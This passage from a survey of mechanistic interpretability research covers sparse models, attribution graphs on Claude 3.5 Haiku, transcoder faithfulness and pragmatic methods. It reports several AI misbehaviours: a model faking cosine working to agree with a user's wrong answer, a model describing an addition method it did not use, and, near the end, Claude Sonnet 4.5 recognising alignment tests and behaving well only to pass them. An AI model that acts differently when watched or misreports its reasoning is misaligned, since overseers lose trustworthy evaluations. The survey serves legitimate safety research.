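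In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao compares these circuits with the one for names. That circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and leaves out the MLP blocks. The new circuits need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviour that Gao considers roughly as complex. Closing a quotation mark seems easier than choosing a name, so a fairer comparison is the new circuit that works out whether a variable is a set or a piece of text. It copies the variable's name to the place where the program defines it, then uses the name to look up the definition later. This takes two heads and seven channels.

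Gao and colleagues also tested faithfulness somewhat more strictly than Wang and colleagues did. Wang and colleagues replaced the heads outside the circuit with averages over sentences with the same grammar, so those heads could still supply some useful information. Gao and colleagues used averages over all the training data, which carry almost no information about the task. The circuits still worked, and the model did much worse when the researchers removed only the circuit.

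Even so, passing this test doesn't prove that the model works as described. The search looks for any small set of parts that can do the task, so it could find one that does it differently from the whole model. The mistakes with brackets are better evidence, because the researchers predicted them from the circuit and then found them in the complete model. Gao and colleagues say that full confidence would require a test called causal scrubbing, in which researchers swap activity between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. For example, they could replace the activity of the neuron for quotation mark type with its activity on another text that has the same type. If the explanation is right, the swap should make no difference.

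The researchers also chose three circuits to interpret by hand because these looked simple, and each took about a day. The bracket circuit is more complicated than their short description suggests, since it leaves out 59 attention channels and neurons with 1,217 connections between them.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights is more capable and has simpler circuits, but Gao and colleagues could not keep models easy to interpret beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) describes the same limit and still lists the cost of training as a drawback. Engineers can therefore make a model easier to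 interpret by making it sparse, but companies are unlikely to pay 100 times as much for a chatbot.

### From new models to existing ones

One objection is that Gao and colleagues explained models they had built to be explained, while the models people use are no easier to understand than before. Gao accepts that this makes the comparison with the name circuit harder, but he thinks the comparison still has value because he guesses that researchers can extend the method to existing models.

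Some early evidence supports this. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's at every layer. They gave both models text that opened with a double quotation mark, then changed the sparse model's channel for the type of mark to indicate a single one. Translating this change into the ordinary model made that model much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect.

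These experiments show that the sparse model can help researchers control the ordinary one, but not that both work in the same way, since Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders were also good at changing what a model did. Gao and colleagues do not expect their method to explain a whole leading model. They suggest using it on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, or building a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3 and looking for motifs that also occur in ordinary models. They also say that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

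*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain single weights. It finds that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models. That would bring researchers closer to explaining a whole sparse model, since the weights that are zero need no explanation. Looking at weights one at a time reveals much less about ordinary models.

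Researchers may be able to avoid training a new model by splitting up the weights of an existing one. Most methods, including sparse autoencoders, split up a model's activity. Weight decomposition instead writes the weights as a sum of simpler components, chosen so that only a few of them matter for any one input. A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows how this can help:

| | Weights for the first output | Weights for the second output |
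|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Component A | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Component B | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

The two components add up to the whole layer. If both inputs are 1, component B contributes 1 − 1 = 0 to the first output and −1 + 1 = 0 to the second, so both outputs of 4 come from component A. If the inputs are 1 and −1, component A contributes nothing, and component B produces outputs of 1 + 1 = 2 and −1 − 1 = −2. The layer uses all four of its weights in both cases, but only one component contributes to the outputs in each, so a researcher can study the two components separately.

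This approach applies to existing models because the components have to add up to the trained weights. Gao calls two versions of it, APD and SPD, a promising alternative to training sparse models, and *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) applies a related idea to finding circuits. But any set of weights can be split up in endless ways, and researchers need a way to find the split that matches how the model works. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* still treats finding such a split for ordinary models as future work, and uses sparse models to develop methods that researchers could apply once they have it.

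## Tracing single answers in a production language model

Gao and colleagues could find circuits with a dozen parts because they had trained their models to have few connections. AI companies don't train their products that way. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model the company already offered to customers. They built a more readable copy of part of the model and used it to trace how the model arrived at particular answers. They described the work as biology, and it is probably the fullest attempt yet to study a language model as biologists study an organism.

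### Building a copy that researchers can read

The copy is a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Instead of rewriting a model's activity at one point, it takes what goes into an MLP block and predicts what comes out, so its features stand in for the block's calculation. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can add to the output of the MLP block in that layer and in every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method:

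1. Researchers train the transcoder to match the outputs of the model's MLP blocks with as few active features as possible. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at any one word or part of a word. With these features in place of the MLP neurons, the copy is called a replacement model.
2. They choose a prompt and add an error node wherever the copy's activity differs from the original's. This is a correction that makes up the difference. Nobody can interpret it, but it shows how much the explanation leaves out.
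3. They take the attention patterns from the original model, which determine the words it reads from at each point, and hold them fixed.
4. They draw an attribution graph of how the features, error nodes and words of the prompt affect one another and the output.
5. They prune the graph by removing the parts that contribute least. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour.
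6. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.
7. They go back to the original model, strengthen or suppress a group of features, and check whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

Fixing the attention patterns makes the effects easy to add up. Suppose a feature for Texas has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", so it contributes 1.5. If another feature contributes 1 and an error node contributes 0.5, the total is 3, and half of it comes from the Texas feature.

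The corrections guarantee that the copy gives exactly the same output as the original, so this match is no evidence that the explanation is right. Without them, the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of about 22% on the researchers' measure. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the best uncorrected copy chose the same next word as the original in half of the test cases, and the test left out the easiest words. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from step 7. Even there, the method holds some earlier layers at preset values, so certain predicted effects are bound to appear. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's final output, which don't have this problem.

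### From Dallas to Austin

The first example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could first identify the state and then its capital. The graph shows several paths:

- Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
- Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capital cities.
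- The Texas features and the capital-city features together activate features that promote "Austin".
- The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly, without going through Texas.

Lindsey and colleagues then changed these groups of features in the original model:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress Dallas | Texas features weaken, capital-city features hardly change, and the model names other state capitals |
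| Suppress "capital" | Capital-city features weaken, and Texas features hardly change |
| Suppress the capital-city features | The model gives an answer that is not a capital |
| Suppress Texas and activate California | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The last result is the most convincing, because a model that had only memorised a sentence about Dallas should not have produced California's capital when the researchers inserted the California features. They found those features by tracing the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The later features seem to combine whatever state they receive with the request for a capital. When the researchers inserted places that were not US states, they sometimes had to activate the features more strongly to change the answer.

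Lindsey and colleagues point out that the two routes from Dallas to Austin form one of Alon's motifs, the feed-forward loop. Dallas activates Texas, and both activate Austin. They say such loops are common in their graphs, but they base this on reading many graphs, whereas Alon's group counted the loops in *E. coli* and compared them with shuffled networks. The loop in *E. coli* is also known to filter out brief signals, but no comparable function is known for the loop in the model.

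### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to continue a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

Besides affecting the last word, the "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which made the model more likely to write "like" earlier in the line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Suppressing them at any other position had no effect on the rhyme.

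The researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One line they list as a success with "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare".

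They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always choose its rhyme in advance, or the transcoder has no features for some of the words the model chooses, and we can't tell which from the graphs.

### Two routes to 95

To add 36 and 59, the model uses two main routes at once. One route estimates the size of the answer. Its features respond to a number near 36 and a number near 60, and they activate a feature for sums near 92. The other route computes the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates features for sums that end in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

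When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98. This fits the explanation, because the first route still puts the answer in the nineties, and 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a final 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, in which you add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The graph doesn't show the model using this method. In training, the model learned to add and to explain addition as separate skills, and its explanation isn't a report of its calculation.

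The model also used the feature for 6 + 9 to add in at least two very different settings where the text showed no sum. One was a table of astronomical measurements, each lasting about 39 minutes. The latest had started at minute 6, so the model had to predict an end time of minute 45. The other was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives the publication year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

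Addition is unusually easy to study, because researchers can test a feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes when they first labelled the features from examples of text. They mistook the 6 + 9 feature for one that detects sums ending in 5, because a 5 often came next. They expect labels to be less reliable for behaviours such as refusing a request, where nobody can list all the cases.

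### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published examples where the method had worked, and they call these a biased sample. Even in these cases, they say, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. We therefore can't use the examples to estimate how much researchers understand of the model.

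One reason the method fails is that it takes attention patterns as given. Consider the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the interesting part, which is that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". Older methods could explain this. When the model picks option B in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that it copied the letter B but not how it identified 1945 as the right year. Researchers have since proposed an extension that also traces attention.

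In other cases, error nodes hide the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model for malware in a prompt with scrambled capitals and spelling, and the model refused. Almost every node at the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This is a serious weakness for safety work, since people who want to misuse a model often write strange prompts.

Features can also be too narrow. The researchers wrote 12 prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. Larger transcoders made this worse, because they divided the same idea among more features. Grouping features by hand avoids the problem, but it takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

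Finally, the graphs show only active features, but sometimes an inactive feature explains the answer. In conversations, Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for being unable to answer are active by default, and the names of famous people suppress them. To explain why the model made up a fact, researchers need to know what switched these features off. They found this circuit by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, but they had to know which prompts to compare.

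When the method works, a trained researcher can often spot the key mechanism within ten minutes and get the overall picture in an hour or two, though the tests take longer. Lindsey and colleagues advise against treating a graph that shows nothing alarming as much evidence of safety, because they think there's a significant chance that the method would miss a dangerous mechanism.

### The right output by the wrong route

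A transcoder can copy a model's outputs without copying its method. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a simple example, which Olah describes as very preliminary. A small network takes a list of numbers and removes any minus signs, treating each number separately. Olah trained a transcoder to imitate this network. About 5% of the training examples were the same list, with 1s in the first three places and 0s elsewhere.

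The transcoder learned one feature that recognises this list and produces all three outputs, because its training rewarded it for using few features. The outputs are correct, but the original network does not treat this list specially. If we change the first number slightly, only the first output changes in the original. In the transcoder, the second and third outputs change too, because the same feature produces all three. Olah largely fixed this by also training the transcoder to respond to small changes in the same way as the original.

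Cross-layer transcoders have another problem that matters more for the Dallas example. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a hand-built network that answers a question about four yes-or-no inputs in two steps. The first layer checks whether exactly one of the first two inputs is "yes" and does the same for the last two. The second layer checks whether both conditions hold.

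The transcoder reproduced the network's activity perfectly for all 16 possible inputs without using any features in the second layer. A longer account of the same work explains that it had a first-layer feature for each of the four inputs that lead to "yes", and that these features wrote the final answer directly. Someone who read its graph would think that the network looked up the answer in a table. Training penalizes the transcoder for each active feature but adds little penalty when a feature that is already active writes to more layers, which favors skipping steps.

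There are signs of this in real language models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders had about the same number in every layer. This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows the true circuits. One commenter argued that a skipped step matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. That standard seems too weak for some purposes, because a researcher who wants to know whether a model reasons or remembers needs to see the steps even if the predictions are right.

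This kind of error makes reasoning look like memory, so the direct path from Dallas to Austin might include real steps that the transcoder skipped. The error can't explain why Texas appeared in the graph for Dallas, and swapping Texas for California confirmed that step in the original model.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested how well the graphs predict how removing a feature affects other features. The predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graphs ranked every effect correctly. When they made the same change to the copy and the original model, the two responded similarly one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for single steps than for long chains of steps.

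### What one traced answer can establish

Lindsey and colleagues call their examples existence proofs. The Dallas case shows that the model can identify a state before naming its capital, and did so on this prompt. It doesn't show how often the model does this, or whether it answers questions about rivers or prime ministers the same way. Similarly, someone who sees a crow bend a wire into a hook learns that crows can make tools, but not how many do.

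Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "execution traces" in an August 2025 report written jointly with researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. A trace can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. To explain that, researchers have to compare many traces and work out what they have in common.

One trace can still suggest predictions about other prompts. In one example, a user asked for help with a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and said they had worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The graph showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5. If so, suggesting a different answer should change the working, and it did. The model consistently reached whatever answer the user suggested. When the problem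 instead used the square root of 64, which the model could calculate, it always got 8 for the root. Someone who knew that chatbots tend to agree with their users might have predicted the first result without a graph, but the graph also showed where the 0.8 came from.

Comparing many traces may also show that the features were the wrong way to describe a mechanism. Other researchers have found that some language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotation, much as Nanda and colleagues' small network adds angles. The attribution graphs for addition instead show a collection of separate rules. The joint report attributes this difference to transcoders, which can "shatter" a smooth shape into many features. If so, the rules and the helix may describe the same mechanism, with the helix as the shorter description.

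### How the model decides where to break a line

In one study of the same model, researchers got from separate features to a simpler description. Many documents, such as old emails and computer code, have lines of limited width. To continue one, a model has to predict where each line ends, although it receives the text as a list of numbers and can't see the page. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

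In Gurnee and colleagues' main example, lines can have up to 50 characters, and the current line has 42. Adding a space and the word "tin" would bring it to 46, so the word fits. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. To predict the break, the model needs the length of the current line, the maximum width and the length of the next word. They tested widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks well at every width.

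An attribution graph for this example showed features for the current position, the width of the previous line and the distance to the limit. The researchers looked at much more text and found ten features that together track the number of characters in the line. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65.

These ranges are approximate because each feature's activity rises and falls gradually, and both features were active at 42 characters. The ranges get wider as the line gets longer. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, which are neurons in a mouse's brain that fire when it is in a particular spot, and to curve detectors in image models.

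The ten features are points along a single curve that twists through six dimensions. The model's activity moves along this curve as the line gets longer. A second curve represents the maximum width. Some attention heads rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other when the line has a certain number of characters left. Several heads do this for different distances, and together they give a fairly precise estimate of the remaining space. The model then combines this estimate with the length of the next word.

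To test the account, the researchers removed the six dimensions, which made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its other predictions. They also replaced the activity for 42 characters with the average activity for another count, and this changed whether the model started a new line. They found character sequences that interfere with the attention heads and disrupt the model's character count, which they compare to visual illusions.

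This explains a behaviour over a wide range of documents, so it's more general than a single trace. It also covers attention, which the graphs leave out. Gurnee and colleagues say that describing a mechanism as many separate features imposes a "complexity tax", and that the curve reduces it. But finding the curve took a lot of work, and it helped that they knew which quantity to look for. It's much less clear what the equivalent quantity would be for honesty or a legal argument.

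The graph was still useful. As an experiment, the researchers had first tried to explain the behaviour without it, and made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. This is better evidence for the method than if the graph had confirmed what everyone expected.

### The same tools on other models

Outside researchers can't check most of this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because Anthropic has not released its weights. They can use the method on open models with a free library that Anthropic announced in *open source circuit tracing*. By August 2025, people had made more than 7,000 attribution graphs on the website Neuronpedia. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the method to models that also take images.

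The joint report found the step through Texas in Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, along with direct paths from Dallas to Austin. The first version of the library used transcoders that each cover one layer. If this graph also used them, the direct paths are less likely to be a result of the method skipping steps.

Other replications gave less tidy results. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* looked at how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. The joint report describes some features that make sense, such as one that responds to years ending near 11 and promotes larger numbers, but also one that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. The resulting explanation also differed somewhat from an earlier one of the same behaviour, probably because transcoders tend to learn narrow features.

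In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the line-breaking mechanism in four open models. They found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks. They also found that some automatically written descriptions of position-tracking features were wrong.

The rhyming result has had the most thorough follow-up. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count behaviour as planning only if the model meets two conditions. It must represent a later word in a way that causes it to produce that word (forward planning), and that representation must also make it choose earlier words that lead up to the later one (backward planning).

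They first tested open Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only because "accountant" comes after it. The largest model they traced, with 14 billion weights, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the smallest models always chose "a". Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote "an". Suppressing these features made the models worse at choosing "an", and strengthening them corrected many mistakes.

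Rhyming couplets gave a different result. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed. To test whether these words prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the changed one, then had the model complete each while they steered it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often for both lines. The models were planning the rhyme in advance, but showed little sign of choosing the earlier words to lead up to it.

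The planning that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku isn't a general property of language models. In Hanna and Ameisen's study, planning increased with size among the Qwen models, so a larger model might plan more, but the study covered only that family. Their test is also stricter than checking whether a line changes when researchers insert a new word. Running it on Claude would show how far the earlier words in the rewritten lines set up the endings.

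Researchers may also be able to trace circuits without a replacement model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that a model's own neurons describe its activity as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do, and they trace circuits directly through the neurons. This would avoid the risk that a copy of the MLP blocks works differently from the original. But Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that transcoder features did substantially better than neurons on all their measures, so how well neurons perform may depend on how researchers select and score them.

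## What the biological framing leads researchers to expect

Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An engineer who could explain a quarter of a machine's outputs would probably feel that the work had hardly begun, but a biologist studying an unfamiliar animal might be pleased. People who think of interpretability as biology tend to use the biologist's standard. They accept tested hypotheses and case studies, without the guarantees an engineer would want or the theory a physicist would want. They also hope to treat a model's problems before they fully understand the model, as doctors do with patients. Biology's record justifies some of these expectations, but researchers can also use the comparison to excuse a lack of progress.

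### Hopes and forecasts

Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, points out that training goes straight from a goal to the weights, so interpretability researchers are trying to recover something like source code that never existed. He suspects that any interesting network is harder to work out than the kernel of the Linux operating system would be for someone who knew nothing about it. But he thinks people too often treat interpretability as either easy or impossible, whereas nobody concludes from the difficulty of biology that cells are impossible to understand. He suggests first understanding small parts of a network rigorously, then gradually enlarging them.

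This is a good answer to the engineer who refused to look at an evolved circuit, but it doesn't indicate how long the work will take. Biologists have studied cells for well over a century, and in 2022 they still didn't know what a fifth of the genes in a deliberately simplified cell did. AI companies release new models every few months, so even if researchers can understand a model, they might not manage it until newer ones have replaced it.

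Yudkowsky and Soares draw a gloomier lesson from the same comparison. In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It*, they call interpretability researchers "the biochemists of AI". They argue that biochemists understand our internal organs far better than anyone understands the inside of an AI, even though biochemists can't read out the position of every atom. They attribute this partly to biochemistry being older and better funded, but also take it as a sign that interpretability is hard. They guess that the field has covered between 1/50th and 1/5,000th of the distance it must cover to deal with AI's main problems. That range spans a factor of 100, and nobody has a unit for measuring such progress, so the guess mostly reflects their pessimism. They still support the work, and once urged a large philanthropic foundation to spend a billion dollars on it. They also guess that, as of early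 2025, interpretability received about 0.01% as much funding as work to make AI more capable. If that is roughly right, slow progress is weaker evidence of impossibility than it would be if many people had tried hard to advance the field.

Amodei was much more hopeful in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models, an "MRI for AI". Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He also thought that AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so he described a race between interpretability and the models. Anthropic had by then found over 30 million features in one commercial model, but he thought even a small model might have a billion or more concepts, in which case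 Anthropic had found at most 3%.

These forecasts differ more in tone than in substance. Yudkowsky and Soares measure the field against Deep Blue, whose makers could explain the entire meaning of every number in the program. Amodei wants to find out whether something is wrong, which requires much less understanding, just as a doctor can see a tumour on a scan without knowing how the brain produces speech.

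After Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, worked out how a small network performs addition as rotation around a circle, he thought researchers might come to understand everything important in a model. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that this ambition "just hasn't worked out very well". Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarized his view as being that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". Nanda used to see a low chance that interpretability would be an enormous deal, and now sees a high chance that it will be a "medium big deal".

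He also talks about inventing "the biology of neural networks". Like Olah, he compares training to evolution and notes that neither process favors results that people can understand. He says biology has been extremely fruitful even though it lacks the elegant laws of physics.

Nanda's reasons for lowering his hopes come from language models, though, and don't depend on the comparison with biology. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, a model looks up the fact. It probably also makes "basketball" a little more likely because the word "Jordan" appears, and again because basketball is a common sport, while other parts keep the answer in English. To understand the answer fully, researchers would have to account for all of these influences. Nanda compares this to knowing that someone is talking 1% faster than usual because they slept half an hour less.

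### Doing without guarantees

Some people hoped that interpretability would let a company guarantee that a model is not deceiving its users. To do that, researchers would have to explain so much of the model that the unexplained part was too small to contain any deception. Nanda doesn't expect interpretability or any other method ever to provide such a guarantee. He compares it to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you.

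The difficulty of getting guarantees comes mostly from the size of the models, although the comparison with a person makes it sound like a property of minds. Training also produced the network with ten weights, and the Alignment Research Center's researchers can say exactly which pairs of numbers it gets wrong. Guarantees got weaker in Gross and colleagues' work because the shorter proofs had to use the worst case for everything the explanation left out. That problem grows with the size and untidiness of a network, whether or not the network resembles an organism. Someone who says that we can't expect guarantees from something grown is therefore excusing a failure that needs a more specific explanation, though they are probably right about today's largest models.

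Biology better supports the other half of the change, treating every explanation as a hypothesis. Nanda told 80,000 Hours about his paper on how small networks learn a family of mathematical operations. The evidence looked very good, but follow-up work found that he and his co-authors had missed important details and that their evidence fitted more than one explanation. The same thing happened to the biologists with Lazebnik's radio, and it can happen to careful people with full access to the system.

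Nanda now puts more trust in work that succeeds at a practical task. If one team can find a model's hidden goal faster than teams without its technique, he doesn't mind if the team has missed some nuance. That is a sensible way to test a tool, but a weaker test of whether the team's account of the model is correct, since people can use a wrong explanation successfully for a long time.

### Case studies and the search for something more general

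A biologist who learns how one *E. coli* cell digests lactose has learned how billions of others do it, because they descend from the same ancestors. Evolutionary theory also gives biologists some idea of which species are likely to share a mechanism. Researchers who trace how a language model produces one answer have no comparable theory for predicting which other answers, or which other models, work the same way. Biology's record is therefore a good reason to start with case studies, but it doesn't justify relying on them alone.

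In a 2025 essay for AI Frontiers that rejects the mechanistic approach, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott list several interpretability findings that didn't hold up. In 2021, researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron in BERT, an early Google language model, and saw a clear pattern. When they used a different collection of sentences, they saw a different pattern instead. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that seemed to carry out one task. Those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly, so other parts must also have been involved.

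Evolutionary biologists call plausible but untested explanations "just-so stories", after Rudyard Kipling's tales, such as the one about how the leopard got its spots. In *High level approaches to rigor in interpretability*, a researcher with a reputation for disliking mechanistic interpretability uses the same phrase for much of the field's early work, but adds that the work has since improved.

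A mathematician who commented on Gao's essay suggested that researchers might be able to divide all the inputs that matter into small regions and find a correct mechanistic explanation for each. There might still be no single explanation that covers them all. Every case study could then succeed without the results adding up to a global explanation, and better testing would not remove this possibility. To predict the response to a new prompt, researchers would also need a reliable way to tell which region it belonged to.

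Hendrycks and Hiscott think that researchers should work from the top down, starting with patterns of activity spread over many neurons rather than with single neurons and circuits. This approach is called representation engineering. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that a model often keeps most of its behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, and they think this suggests that the model's organisation matters more than any one component.

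They also argue that a short explanation must leave out the rare cases that no simple rule handles correctly, and that these cases are often the dangerous ones. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem ages ago.

This is a serious objection to any explanation that fits on a page, but biologists' explanations of *E. coli* fill many shelves and are still useful. The objection also applies to representation engineering, because researchers who reduce honesty to one pattern of activity are compressing the model too and may miss the same rare cases. Biology doesn't clearly favour the top-down approach either. Hopfield explained the accuracy of protein production by working through individual reactions, including a wasteful step that would have made no sense to someone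 who looked only at the whole cell.

A more pessimistic argument is that ecology is the best guide to what people can know about large models. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without working through every day in between, but ecologists have no such shortcut for predicting what an invasive species will do to a lake. If an AI agent acting in the world is more like the lake, the most efficient way to find out what it will do is to run it and watch. Reading every weight won't help, because the obstacle is the lack of a shortcut rather than a lack of data.

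On this view, researchers should settle for rough models that predict a few things well. One of biology's best examples explains why most animals have about as many sons as daughters. If males are scarce, each son has more offspring on average than each daughter, so parents who tend to have sons leave more grandchildren until the numbers even out. This explanation requires no knowledge of the animal's cells. But such precise predictions are rare in biology, and each covers only one of an animal's many traits.

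The ecological argument is strongest against the hope of predicting a long series of actions in a messy environment. It is weaker against the hope of explaining what has already happened, which ecologists can often do. Researchers can also test whether shortcuts exist. Wu and colleagues found one for the average output of certain untrained networks, and Lindsey and colleagues could identify which rhyme Claude 3.5 Haiku had represented internally before it wrote the line. These shortcuts are small, but the comparison with ecosystems alone would not have led researchers to expect them.

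### Treatment before full understanding

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out, in 1971, how it reduces pain and inflammation. Researchers in pragmatic interpretability similarly hope to get useful results without fully understanding the networks they study. In December 2025 Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. Instead, the team would choose a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, then find a "proxy task" on today's models to measure progress towards solving it. It would try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and develop something more complicated only if those failed.

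The team was disappointed with ambitious interpretability research, including its own. The team's main example is the sparse autoencoder, which it had spent much of 2024 working on. Researchers had been scoring sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reproduced a model's activity with a given number of features. The team's scores improved, but nobody knew what a given score meant for understanding the model.

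When the team put autoencoders to use, it expected that a detector built from a few meaningful features would handle unfamiliar text better than an ordinary one, because it would be less likely to rely on coincidences in the training data. This was mostly false. Results were also poor when researchers used autoencoders to try to make a model forget something. Autoencoders did help people notice things they hadn't thought to look for, such as features for whether a model knows about a person. The team cut back its work on autoencoders after concluding that they are good for discovery, but that researchers who already know what they want to study do better by collecting examples of it.

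One simple alternative is a probe. Researchers record a model's activity on, say, harmful and harmless requests, and use ordinary statistics to find a combination of numbers that distinguishes the two. Nanda's team tried this on harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks that had not been used to build the probe. The model often complied, but the probe still detected from its activity that the request was harmful. Wiblin put the detection rate at 99.9%, and Nanda told 80,000 Hours that this was technically true but would impress people more than it should. People had not yet had much chance to design jailbreaks that would fool the probe. Even so, a probe takes little enough compute to run on every conversation, and sparse autoencoders did worse on this task.

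The team's best example of pragmatic work comes from Anthropic. When the company ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic weakened this recognition with a method called steering. As a simplified example, suppose a model's activity at some point consists of two numbers, which are 3 and 1 for a prompt that looks like a test, and 1 and 1 for a similar prompt that doesn't. The difference, 2 and 0, is the steering vector. If the activity during an audit is 2.5 and 4, subtracting the vector leaves 0.5 and 4, and the model continues its computation with those values.

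Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in about 8% of cases when the researchers subtracted the vector. The vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. The researchers' understanding of what was happening inside the model was very incomplete.

This is probably the clearest case so far of interpretability changing a company's assessment of a model it was about to release. The true rate of misbehaviour could be higher than 8%, because steering removed only part of the model's awareness. It could also be lower, because changing a model's activity can cause bad behaviour as a side effect. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges that ruling out this side effect is a core difficulty. One check is to subtract an unrelated vector of the same size and see whether the model misbehaves just as often.

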